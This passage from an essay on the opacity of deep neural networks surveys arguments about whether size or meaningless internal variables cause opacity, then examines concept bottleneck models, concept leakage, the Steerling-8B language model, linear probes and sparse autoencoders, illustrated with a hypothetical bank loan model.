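His main example is a 2014 experiment by Baldi and colleagues, in which several kinds of algorithm tried to identify traces of interesting particles in simulated collisions. Some of the inputs were low-level quantities that come almost directly from the detector, such as the momentum of a track. Others were high-level quantities that physicists calculate from these, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it could reach the detector. The simpler algorithms did much worse without the high-level quantities. A deep network outperformed them with the low-level quantities alone, and improved only modestly when it received the others as well. Baldi and colleagues concluded that the network had learned the insight in the physicists' formulas by itself. Some part of it apparently served the same purpose as those formulas, but nothing in the network marked which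 part.

In 2018, Chang and colleagues found a way to identify such quantities. They removed the information about one quantity from the data and checked how much worse the network performed. For one version of a hypothetical new particle, removing the mass left the network unable to tell signal from background. For another, the network kept some of this ability until they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly off.

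They learned from this what the network relied on without interpreting any weights. It worked because they had a list of likely quantities to remove. Boge expects more trouble when scientists use networks to explore data that no theory covers, since the decisive quantity may be one that nobody has thought of. New concepts can take a long time to form, and he cites Michael Faraday's lines of magnetic force, which took two decades to develop fully.

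Humphreys's account of representational opacity also concerns the content of the model. As Emanuele Ratti explains it in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, deep networks use implicit and distributed representations. Working out what an implicit representation refers to takes some inference or transformation, and often nobody knows which one. In a distributed representation, many nodes together represent each feature, and each node helps represent many features, as in the colour example. Most scientific models are local by comparison, with one variable for each thing they represent. A psychiatrist who prepares brain scans for a model by hand might choose cortical thickness as a variable. If the network constructs its own variables from the scans, she may find none that correspond to anything in psychiatry.

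Humphreys and Alvarado also raised the possibility that some of these representations are permanently unknowable. This would be a much more serious problem than superposition, which can be solved by finding the right direction. It is hard to see how anyone could confirm that a representation is unknowable, because a longer search might still find its meaning.

The meaning the engineer is looking for may not exist yet. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, argues that a generic network, built with few theoretical constraints, falls short of the conditions for scientific representation. On demanding accounts of representation, scientists must interpret a model for it to represent something, and they ordinarily don't do this with such networks. Boge takes a similar view. He accepts that researchers can associate a node with edges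 or hues in a picture, but he regards talk of a model inside the network as a metaphor until some scientist constructs that model. The engineer currently has no meaning for unit 317 to offer the applicant, and if Kieval and Boge are right, he has to give it one and then show that the interpretation holds up.

Ratti thinks Humphreys overstates the damage, because representational opacity hinders only some aims. Biologists who use machine learning only to sort tumours into molecular classes can compare the results with clinical and laboratory measurements. To learn the mechanism of a cancer, they would have to match parts of the model with biological entities and processes, which he considers impossible. The applicant's aim resembles the search for a mechanism, since she already has the classification and wants to know what led to it.

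### How this differs from a long computation

Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem is too long for anyone to check, but its method is familiar. Their program had to show that each of 1,834 basic maps needs no more than four colours. Duede and Davey (2024) point out in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that Appel and Haken could in principle say at any moment which map the computer was on and how far it had got in looking for a colouring, just as they would have done by hand.

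Duede and Davey then imagine a network that has learned from examples to tell whether a map can be coloured in this way and has never been wrong in tests. After about a minute, it reports that all 1,834 maps can be. An observer might know which map the network is processing but couldn't say how it evaluates that map, so in Creel's terms the network lacks functional transparency. Duede and Davey conclude that the network hasn't carried out the mathematicians' reasoning for them, so its answer, unlike that of Appel and Haken's program, doesn't justify belief on purely rational grounds.

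Some critics object to any calculation that follows no method anyone can state, however short the calculation is. They would accept a proof produced by a network, even if it was too long for any person to read, provided that a transparent program then checked it.

Unlimited time would seem to remove the opacity of a long proof but not that of a trained network. A mathematician who lived long enough could follow all of Appel and Haken's proof and understand each step as part of the search for a colouring. If she worked through all of the network's arithmetic, she would have only more numbers. However, Duede and Davey themselves attribute the opacity of trained networks largely to their extremely high dimensionality and nonlinearity. High dimensionality is a matter of size, so this explanation leaves open whether the numbers' lack of meaning is a separate problem.

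### Søgaard's argument that size is to blame

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Anders Søgaard calls a network inference-opaque if human experts can't say, on inspecting it, why in general it predicts a certain output from a certain input. He asks which properties of deep networks are sufficient to cause this.

To test whether a property makes models opaque, Søgaard proposes adding it to a model that everyone finds transparent. If the model becomes opaque, the property is sufficient for opacity. He rejects the reverse test, which removes the property from an opaque network to see whether it becomes transparent, because a network may have several sources of opacity at once. Similarly, a book with a difficult topic and long sentences would still be hard to read if its sentences were shortened.

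His transparent models are a small decision tree and a small naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from each input separately. He tests five properties that are common in deep networks:

| Property | Argument | Sufficient for inference-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size: a very large number of weights | Nobody can keep track of a tree with millions of nested questions | Yes |
| Continuity: values on a scale instead of yes or no | A small tree can ask about height and age and remain easy to follow | No |
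| Nonlinearity: effects that change abruptly or level off | Small decision trees are nonlinear, and so are simple tax systems | No |
| Instrumentality: internal variables without a defined meaning | A small tree stays readable if one question concerns a compound of several inputs | No |
| Incrementality: training on small batches, one after another | A network that got the same weights by pure chance would be exactly as hard to read | No |

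Søgaard argues that size can make a model opaque, even though someone could go through a huge naive Bayes classifier one weight at a time. In a 50-word film review, four positive words might outweigh two negative ones, and in a 100-word review, eight might outweigh four. Saying that these eight words outweigh these four is a crude explanation, but as reviews get longer, the lists become too long to hold in short-term memory. Burrell's spam filter works in much the same way, so Søgaard could say that people can't find a reason in its weights only because there are too many words.

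Søgaard illustrates nonlinearity with a two-step calculation. The first step multiplies a number by 3 and adds 4 if the number is above 30, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The second step multiplies the result by 4 and adds 3 if the result is above 15. A reader can work out that numbers up to 15 stay the same, numbers above 15 and up to 30 become 4x + 3, and larger numbers become 12x + 19. Most people could not do the same for a chain of fifty such steps, but Søgaard attributes that difficulty to the number of steps, and therefore to size.

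He uses a similar example against the philosopher John Zerilli, who holds that a linear model can be inspected piece by piece however large it gets, but that a nonlinear one can't. Suppose a rule labels a prediction "confident" if its probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2. The rule is nonlinear but easy to understand.

The most natural objection is that deep networks have all these properties together. Søgaard answers that other methods are also large, instrumental and incremental, such as online random forests, which combine many decision trees and update them as data arrive. Small versions of these are clearly transparent. He has found no small model that is inference-opaque, and he proposes the "bold empirical hypothesis" that there are none. He admits he has no proof that size is the only sufficient source of inference-opacity, since there may be properties he hasn't considered.

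### Mass, density and variables without a name

Søgaard's case against missing meaning depends on his account of instrumentality. He argues that hidden nodes are mixtures of other variables, and that people use such mixtures all the time. Physicists, for example, calculate momentum by multiplying velocity by mass, which is itself the product of volume and density. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, the hidden nodes are no more complex than that. A small decision tree that splits on mass is still transparent, so adding a compound variable doesn't make a model opaque.

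Mass makes this test too easy. It is a compound of volume and density, but people already had the concept before they saw the tree. They can weigh things, and they know what else depends on mass. A fairer test would add a compound that nobody has a word for, such as z = 1.7 × volume − 0.4 × density, and have the tree split on whether z is above 3.

Søgaard does fairly well on this harder test too. A reader who has the formula for z can say which objects pass and that a larger volume helps. She may find z an odd thing to ask about, but she can explain any output in terms of volume and density, which have meanings. Similarly, neither unit in the network with three colours and two units has a good name, but a reader with the five-row table can still see everything the network does.

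One could object that learned compounds in real networks differ in kind from a product of two familiar quantities. Søgaard anticipates this objection and answers that a compound of many inputs is hard to understand because it has so many inputs, which makes the objection one about size. He acknowledges in a footnote that parameters can play more or less complex roles, and that a product of shifted sine waves is harder to grasp than a sum of whole numbers. One design may need a million parameters to express what another expresses in a thousand. But he maintains that opacity results from size across such designs.

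Burrell's two programs are almost the same size, so they are a useful check on whether size explains opacity. The digit recogniser has 64 inputs, 25 hidden nodes and one output for each of the ten digits, which gives 64 × 25 + 25 × 10 = 1,850 weights. The spam filter has 1,899. Yet a reader can learn a fair amount from the filter's weights, for example that "our" counts against a message and "Nigeria" hardly matters, and next to nothing from the recogniser's. The number of weights can't account for that difference. Søgaard could reply that the recogniser's weights interact and the filter's don't, and he does say that depth adds complexity through interactions. But then counting weights isn't enough to measure opacity, because "size" has to include how the weights interact.

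A comparison that keeps the design constant poses a bigger problem for his view. Suppose two units in the bank's network each add up the same 400 features, with different weights. One closely tracks what a loan officer would call debt burden, and the other tracks nothing that anyone has a name for. The units have the same number of weights and the same kind of formula, so they are equal by any measure of size. Yet the engineer can explain the first unit to the applicant as debt burden but has no way to explain the second.

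Søgaard could answer that the name "debt burden" helps because it shortens the explanation, replacing a formula with 400 terms. That seems right, but whether a short replacement exists depends on whether the variable matches a concept people already have, and one can't determine that by counting parameters.

His test was also designed to find properties that are sufficient on their own, so it can miss one that causes opacity only in combination with another. The random forest example doesn't settle this, because it shows that small models with undefined variables are transparent, while the critic claims that large models are more opaque when they have undefined variables.

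Part of the disagreement is about what counts as explaining why a model gave an output. Søgaard's hypothesis about small models is plausible if tracing the output back to the inputs is enough. But if the explanation has to be a reason that a person would recognise, even a very small filter with a weight of 0.50 for "our" may not provide one. Søgaard says that if Boge is right that only deep networks have what-opacity, it must differ subtly from inference-opacity, but he doesn't try to work out how.

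His argument shows that undefined variables are neither necessary nor sufficient to make a model opaque. It doesn't show that what the variables mean is irrelevant in a large network, where their meaning determines whether anything shorter than the full calculation could serve as an explanation.

### What naming variables would achieve

If a model is opaque partly because its variables lack meaning, naming them addresses that cause directly, but if size is the only cause, naming them helps only when it reduces how much people have to read.

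If a researcher accurately named each of the 1,000 units in the network's last hidden layer, the engineer could say what unit 317 stands for. On Søgaard's view, the model would be as opaque as before, because it would still have 1.4 million weights and a thousand named values are too many to keep in mind. The bank could instead have the network compute its output from only four learned values, called z1 to z4. Anyone could then follow the last step, but the bank could only tell the applicant that z3 was too high, not what z3 stands for.

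Names alone would satisfy the engineer but leave the auditor with most of her work. Four unnamed values would shorten the auditor's final calculation without giving the applicant any useful information. The loan model with four named concepts combines both changes, so if people understood it better, the bank would have to compare it with a version that had four unnamed values to find out which change was responsible.

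Søgaard recommends approximating a large network with a much smaller model. He describes a trade-off between how short such a summary is and how faithful it is to the original. Existing methods can remove 19 out of 20 weights with only a small loss in performance, but the bank's model would still have 70,000, which would take the auditor about 24 days at her old pace. A summary short enough for the applicant would have to leave out far more, and might misdescribe the decision.

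Superposition makes it harder to describe a model in a way that is both meaningful and short. If the units have no single meaning, researchers have to name directions instead, and a layer can hold many more of those than it has units. A full translation of 1,000 unreadable units might be a dictionary of 20,000 readable features. An engineer would then know what the features mean, but an auditor would have a longer list to check. An applicant refused by a bank might benefit more than either of them, because superposition works only when few features are active at a time. If 30 of the 20,000 were active in her case, and a handful of those accounted for most of the refusal, the bank could tell her which ones.

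## Models that decide through named concepts

The bank's loan model with four named concepts is a concept bottleneck model. One component, g, predicts concept values from the input x, c = g(x), and a second component, f, computes the output from those values, y = f(c). At the bank, x is the applicant's 400 features, c is her four concept values, and f is the scoring formula with its threshold. The concepts form a bottleneck because f receives no other information about her.

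Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named and tested this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Researchers had built similar systems for recognising faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues start from an ordinary network, resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and train each unit to match human labels for its concept. Because each unit is assigned a concept before training, the engineer doesn't have to guess afterwards what it stands for, as he does with unit 317. The method requires people to label the concepts in the training data, but not in new cases.

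### Three ways to train the two steps

Koh and colleagues compare three procedures:

- Independent training teaches g to predict the labelled concepts and, separately, teaches f to predict the outcome from the labelled concepts. The two components meet only when the model is in use.
- Sequential training teaches g first and then trains f on g's predictions, mistakes included.
- Joint training adjusts both components at once to make a single quantity, the loss, as small as possible.

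For one training case with k concepts, the joint loss is:

loss = output error + λ × (error on concept 1 + … + error on concept k)

The developers choose λ, a positive number that sets how much weight joint training gives to the concepts. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer need not represent the concepts. When λ is very large, joint training resembles sequential training.

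Koh and colleagues tried all three on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape.

| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
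| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Using concepts did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays. A sequential model matched the ordinary network with about a quarter of the training data. On the birds, the joint model came closest to the ordinary network, and the other two made clearly more mistakes.

### Correcting a concept

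If the model mistakes a smudge on an X-ray for a bone spur, a radiologist can correct the value for bone spurs, and the model will compute a new grade. When the spur is real, she can change the same value to see what the grade would have been without it. She can't do this with an ordinary network, because it has no separate value for bone spurs.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the values recorded in the data. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results when they corrected all ten, probably because its f had learned from true concept values. No radiologists took part, and the bird results assume that people never misjudge a concept, so these estimates of the gains are optimistic.

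Corrections can also fail. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with λ at only 0.01, replacing its predicted concept values with the true ones made its grades slightly less accurate. Evidently f had learned to depend on values that no longer meant what their names suggested.

The knee models used a small three-layer network as f, the step from concepts to output, so even that step couldn't be read at a glance. Replacing the network with a weighted sum gave similar accuracy, but corrections to the concepts helped less, and Koh and colleagues couldn't explain why. An auditor would prefer the weighted sum, but a radiologist who wants to correct the model might be better off with the network.

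### How a correct "yes" can carry the answer

Suppose the bank jointly trains a small model with one yes-or-no concept, "permanent contract". Component g outputs a score between 0 and 1, and staff read any score above 0.5 as "yes". Two past borrowers, a teacher and an electrician, had permanent contracts, but only the teacher repaid her loan.

If g gives both the teacher and the electrician a score of 1, f has to make the same decision for both, and one will be wrong. But if g gives the teacher 0.9 and the electrician 0.6, f can grant loans above 0.75 and get both right. Both scores will count as correct when someone checks the concept, even though the difference between them has nothing to do with contracts and may come from the borrowers' postcodes.

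This is leakage, and it can lower the joint loss. If a wrong decision adds 1 to the loss and a concept error adds λ times its squared distance from the true value, two scores of 1 give a loss of 1, from the one wrong decision. Scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give λ × (0.1² + 0.4²), or 0.17λ, which is much smaller if λ is 1. If λ is 10, those scores give a loss of 1.7, which is worse than 1. But g could then use scores of 1 and 0.9, with f's threshold between them, for a loss of only 0.1, so raising λ shrinks the hidden signal without removing it.

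A new applicant with a permanent contract might get 0.6 and receive a letter giving her contract score as the reason she was refused a loan. The model would have classified her contract correctly, but she would get the loan if the clerk replaced the 0.6 with the true value of 1.

### The experiments that found leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tested for leakage by training models to grade knee X-rays using only one concept each. No single X-ray finding determines the grade, and predicting it from the true value of one concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. But the jointly trained one-concept models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 of the joint model with all ten concepts. Each unit evidently carried much more information than the finding it was named after.

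Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training might be the only kind that works as intended. They regarded the sequential models as close to the true concepts, because g learns those concepts before any training on the grade. But a prediction of a concept shouldn't be more informative than the concept itself, and for nine of the ten concepts, the error was lower with the sequential model's prediction than with the true value, by up to 0.09.

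Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found a clearer case. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and trained g on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer for both was always "no", so it couldn't help tell odd digits from even ones, and guessing would be right half the time. They then trained f on g's scores, and it classified 69% of the digits correctly as odd or even.

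In this experiment, g's training didn't reward leakage, since it didn't involve odd and even numbers. But a graded score reflects how far an image is from the boundary between "4" and "not a 4". Some digits resemble a 4 more than others do, so the scores contain a good deal of information about the shape of every digit, and f learned to use it. Mahinpei and colleagues warn against inferring real correlations from such models. A model's score for "increased tremors" can predict Parkinson's disease well even if the tremors themselves are only weakly related to it in the data.

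*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't reduce accuracy. It gives the example of a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

### Repairs and later tests of them

The most direct fix for leakage is to pass f a yes or no for each concept. In the bank's small model, 0.6 and 0.9 would both become 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts contained no information about the answer. Models with graded scores were still highly accurate, which could only come from leakage. With yes-or-no values, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should.

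Rounding discards information, because f then treats a score of 0.51 like one of 0.99. It also fails to stop leakage when there are many concepts, since ten yes-or-no values can distinguish 1,024 groups of cases, whatever the concepts are called. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture more about the digits than one might expect.

They also tested concept whitening, a method that trains the concept values to be uncorrelated. They could still predict each concept from units assigned to something else, because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other. For example, if u is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then u and u² are uncorrelated, even though u determines u².

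Independent training prevents f from learning to use hidden differences, because f learns from the labelled concepts. However, the independently trained model misidentified 24.0% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for the jointly trained model. Some of that difference may come from leakage, in which case the jointly trained model is more accurate partly because its concept scores carry information beyond the concepts they are named for.

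*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) measures leakage by comparing how much information a predicted concept and its true value each carry about the output. In the bank example, suppose half of the borrowers with permanent contracts repaid. The true value of "permanent contract" is "yes" for all these borrowers, so it carries no information about which of them repaid. If the model's scores for the concept are 0.9 for those who repaid and 0.6 for those who didn't, the scores carry one bit, so the leakage is one bit. A second measure compares how much two concepts reveal about each other.

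*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both measures to four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052 on leakage about the output, and a version that represents concepts as probability distributions scored 0.108. A design called ECBM scored 0.002 because it predicts the output from the image instead of from its concepts. Little can leak through a concept that the model doesn't use, so a low score is reassuring only if the model uses its concepts to decide.

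These measures also need either true concept values to compare against or data with a known structure. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues validated theirs mainly on synthetic data in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) and left real datasets to future work.

### Missing concepts and side channels

A list of concepts may also be too short. For example, the bank's four concepts don't cover whether a relative has guaranteed the loan, which could matter a great deal.

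Mahinpei and colleagues studied a task with three independent yes-or-no facts, where the output was "yes" if at least two were true. The models had named units for only two of the facts. If those two agree, they determine the output, but otherwise it depends on the third. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly chosen "no" case. Predictions from the true values of the two named facts alone scored 0.875. A jointly trained model scored 0.999, so its two named units must have been carrying information about the third fact as well.

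Mahinpei and colleagues added an unnamed unit to hold the missing information, but the unit didn't consistently learn it and sometimes held information about the named concepts instead.

Koh and colleagues discuss adding a side channel that runs directly from the input to the output. It can recover accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, but it undermines corrections. Suppose the bank adds a side channel to its loan model, and the applicant proves that her debt burden is 0.5 instead of 0.8. The named part of her score rises by 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the side channel has also subtracted 0.4 because of the same debts, the correction doesn't remove that penalty, and nobody can see that it concerns debt. Koh and colleagues suggest training the side channel not to use information that the concepts already cover.

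### Language models with a concept layer

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), so no short list of concepts can cover everything it needs. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built one kind of model that classifies texts and another that writes them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a larger text-writing model from the company Guide Labs.

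| | Sun and colleagues, classifying | Sun and colleagues, writing | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | RoBERTa or GPT-2, two older language models | Llama 3 with 8 billion weights | 8 billion weights, trained with concepts from the start |
| Named concepts | 208 to 476, depending on the dataset | The dataset's own labels, such as four types of news | Over 33,000 |
| What the output is computed from | Named concepts only | Named concepts and an unnamed layer | Named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder |
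| Reported cost | Accuracy within about 0.6 points of an ordinary model | Similar text quality, by their own assessment | Average benchmark results within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times the computation |
| Who measured it | Its developers | Its developers | Its developers |

The classifiers come closest to Koh's design. In one example, the model classifies a restaurant review as negative because the concept "overpriced" outweighs "amazing flavors". When Sun and colleagues switched off "overpriced" throughout the model, 2,726 reviews went from being classified as negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 79% of those reviews complained about the price, so about a fifth had apparently been reclassified for some other reason.

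The way Sun and colleagues labeled the concepts may help explain this. Software scored how similar each review was to each concept. Then, to improve the labels, they set a concept's score to zero whenever the concept belonged to a different class from the review. If "overpriced" belongs to the negative class, a positive review that mentions high prices gets a zero for it. The concept then means something like "overpriced, in a negative review", so its label already includes information about the review's class. Setting these scores to zero raised accuracy by 3.5% on average.

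For writing text, Sun and colleagues added an unnamed layer beside the concepts and trained it so that a separate classifier couldn't detect the concepts in it. They then set the concept for one of 14 topics to a high value and let the model write. The text was about the chosen topic in 76% of cases, compared with 21% without that training. On restaurant reviews, the model's text had a perplexity of 13.0, compared with 6.6 for the ordinary model. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to another language model. Sun and colleagues consider the increase harmless because clumsy text can score around 500.

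*Concept Layers* (2025) objects that these models are built for particular tasks and have concepts only in the last layer. Steerling-8B is meant for general use, but its concepts also come just before the output.

### What passes through Steerling's concepts

Guide Labs announced Steerling-8B in February 2026 as the first model that could trace any token it generates to its context, to concepts a human can understand, and to its training data. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes a bottleneck that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". The technical report by Madsen and colleagues gives a more modest description.

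The main network produces a list of numbers, h, which an ordinary model would use to score the possible tokens. Steerling divides it into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each part contributes separately to a token's score, and the contributions add up exactly to that score. But the remainder is whatever is left of h after the other two parts, so the three parts add up to the same h that an ordinary model would have passed on. The architecture alone therefore doesn't block any of the information in h. During training, Guide Labs sometimes drops the remainder and adds penalties to the loss, both of which push the network to use the concepts.

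Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of these contributions. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, which greatly outnumber the named ones. Suppose the contributions to one token's score have sizes of 2 for named concepts, 5 for unnamed ones and 1 for the remainder. Concepts then supply 87.5% of the total, but named concepts supply only a quarter. If the sizes were 6, 1 and 1, the concepts' share would be the same, but named concepts would supply three quarters. An auditor would need the figure for the named concepts alone. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) says that people can interpret thousands of the unnamed concepts, but that means finding names for learned variables after training.

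The names also need checking. A language model tagged millions of passages, software merged the tags into the list of concepts, and a trained annotator then labelled the rest of the training text. Another language model rated how well the tokens each concept promotes match its name, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a unit can encode information outside its named concept, which is called leakage. If a unit named "sports" also encodes gender, its contribution to a token's score is still calculated correctly, but the name describes only part of what it does. To reduce leakage, they replaced predicted concepts with the labelled ones for part of the training.

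A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* raised the concern that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts have no effect on its decisions. This concern doesn't apply to the model's last step, where the score is an exact sum that includes each named concept's contribution. However, that contribution may be small, and the unit may carry information that its name doesn't cover.

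The other models in the table also had more computation, so the comparison can't show how much the concepts reduce performance. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained smaller models with and without the concept layer on the same data. They report that the layer causes a small shift in how performance improves with computation, and that this shift doesn't grow with model size. The layer makes up about 4% of the model at 8 billion weights. According to Guide Labs, the public software package can run Steerling but doesn't include the code for training it, which makes these results harder for outsiders to repeat.

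### Which step an auditor can read

A short formula for f lets an auditor question the bank's policy as well as its arithmetic. She might object that debt burden counts twice as much as loan size. But component g may still be as unreadable as the old network. Madsen and colleagues likewise say they don't claim that the entire Steerling model is understandable to humans.

The bird models show how strange g can be even when its answers are right. Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a value. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. The researchers admit that the maps may be at fault, but *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) likewise concludes that models can make a prediction about a body part, such as that the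 bill is shorter than the head, without visual information from that part.

The labels may have encouraged this. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concepts, so a crow was labelled as having black wings even when they were out of view. A network can match these labels by recognising the crow first and inferring the wing colour from the species, which reverses the order implied by the design.

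Most of a model's mistakes may also arise in g, which predicts the concepts, rather than in f, which uses them to make the final prediction. In experiments by Margeloiu and colleagues, the independent knee model had an error of 0.44 with predicted concepts but only 0.16 when the same f was given the true ones. A low average concept error can be misleading. Koh's joint bird model got only 3.1% of its concept values wrong, but with 112 concepts, that averages between three and four mistakes per photograph.

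To handle an individual complaint, the auditor may not need to understand g. As long as no side channel affects the result, she can instead check a disputed value against the applicant's payment record. She can also test for leakage by replacing predicted values with true ones across many applicants. If decisions change even where the predicted "yes" or "no" was correct, the scores contain information besides the concept.

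She can't settle every question this way. Suppose she checks 1,000 applicants and finds that g gets the payment history wrong for 30 of them. If all 30 are among the 60 applicants who recently moved from abroad, g is wrong for 3% of applicants overall but for half of that group. She would find this pattern only if she had the payment records and thought to compare that group with the rest. To learn what in the 400 features causes the mistakes, she would have to look inside g, where she would face the same problem the engineer had with unit 317. And for a concept such as "trustworthiness", she would have no record to compare with the score.

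The bank could avoid part of the problem by using a written rule instead of a learned g wherever a rule will do. For example, it could calculate payment history from the number of late payments and the length of the record, and print that rule beside the concept's name. Hospitals would need a learned g because nobody has a comparable rule for finding a bone spur in the pixels of an X-ray.

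## Concepts read out of trained models

A bank that wants to keep its old network can look for concepts in it after training, as the engineer did when he tried to interpret unit 317. This leaves the network unchanged, so the bank loses no accuracy. It is less clear whether a list of concepts found this way removes representational opacity or only describes part of the model.

### Probes for a chosen concept

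The simplest method is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the values its units take for a given input. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the bank's network represents that an applicant has recently moved from abroad. She takes 1,000 past applicants who had moved and 1,000 who hadn't, records the activations of all the units in one hidden layer, and trains a weighted sum of them to tell the two groups apart. If the sum also works for new applicants, the layer contains the information. The probe can find it even if superposition has spread it over many units.

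In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a probe on the language model Gemma 2 to detect harmful requests. Their hardest test used unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Some were harmful requests in a new disguise, and others were harmless requests that only looked dangerous, such as one for synonyms of the words in a harmful text. The probe scored 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

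A probe can only find a concept that somebody thought to look for, and finding it doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers can test whether it does by steering the model along the probe's direction.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes a list

A sparse autoencoder produces a list without anyone choosing the concepts beforehand. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and describes each activation as a sum of a few of them:

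activation ≈ f₁ × direction 1 + f₂ × direction 2 + … + a constant

The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, reads the activation and computes the strengths f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts both halves to reduce a loss with two main parts:

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × penalty for the directions used

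Early sparse autoencoders penalized the total strength of the active directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that this made the strengths too small and the reconstructions worse. Some later versions penalize the number of active directions instead, and others allow only a fixed number to be active.

In an invented example, two units of the bank's network have the values (2, 1.1) for an applicant. The dictionary contains the direction (1, 0.5), which turns out to mean "self-employed", and (0, 1), which means "recently moved from abroad". Twice the first direction gives (2, 1), with a squared error of 0.1², or 0.01. Adding 0.1 times the second makes the reconstruction exact. But if every active direction adds 0.05 to the loss, the total is 0.06 with the first direction alone and 0.10 with both, so training favours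 leaving out the applicant's move.

Suppose the network then computes the risk as 0.1 × unit 1 + 0.75 × unit 2. The real activations give a risk of 1.025, and the bank refuses the loan because this is above 1. The reconstruction gives 0.95, so she would get the loan. The list would describe her only as self-employed, although the part it left out caused the refusal.

### What the reconstruction loses

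Researchers can measure the effect of such omissions by running a model on the reconstructions and checking how much worse its predictions become. Leask and colleagues did this for one layer of the language model GPT-2, using dictionaries of different sizes. In the table, 100% means that the model predicts the next token as well as it does with its real activations. The last two columns define 0% differently, as the model's performance when every activation in the layer is replaced by zero or by its average.

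| Directions in the dictionary | Active at a time, on average | Performance kept (0% = zeros) | Performance kept (0% = averages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 6,144 | 44 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| 49,152 | 42 | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| 98,304 | 44 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

These percentages make the results look better than they are, because a model with a blanked-out layer predicts very badly. If blanking the layer raised the prediction loss from 3 to 13, a score of 98% would mean a loss of 3.2. The loss is a logarithm, so the model would typically give the correct token about 18% less probability. Increasing the dictionary size also has diminishing returns, with the last doubling adding only 0.2 or 0.3 points.

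An average can also hide the loss of a particular concept. Smith and colleagues trained a second probe for harmful requests on an autoencoder's reconstructions. On familiar kinds of prompt, this probe did almost as well as one trained on the real activations, but on unfamiliar kinds its score was 0.048 lower. The autoencoder had evidently discarded information that helped the probe recognise harmful intent.

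### Naming the directions and testing the names

The autoencoder supplies directions without descriptions. To describe a direction, researchers usually collect texts in which it is strongly active and ask a person or another language model what the texts have in common. To test the description, they give it to a language model along with new texts and ask the model to estimate how active the direction is in each. The description's score is the correlation between these estimates and the direction's actual activity.

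Smith and colleagues warn that averaging this score over the whole dictionary can mislead, and they recommend weighting each score by how often the direction is active. If 9,900 directions each respond to one rare pair of words and score 0.9, and 100 are active most of the time and score 0.1, the average is 0.89. But if a typical input activates one of the rare directions and 40 of the common ones, the average score of the active directions is only 0.12. In practice, directions that respond to a large share of all tokens often have no clear meaning, and weak activations are hard to interpret even when strong ones fit the direction's name.

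The list of names also has to be short enough to read. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a maximum of 32 concepts, fewer than the 44 or so active directions here. A language model also has a new set of active directions for every token, so a prompt of 100 tokens would produce around 4,400 entries. The bank would have fewer entries to read because its network processes each applicant only once.

### Different dictionaries give different concepts

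If a model computed with one definite set of concepts, a good method should find that set. Leask and colleagues call such concepts canonical units if they are unique, complete and indivisible. To test whether sparse autoencoders find canonical units, they compared dictionaries of different sizes.

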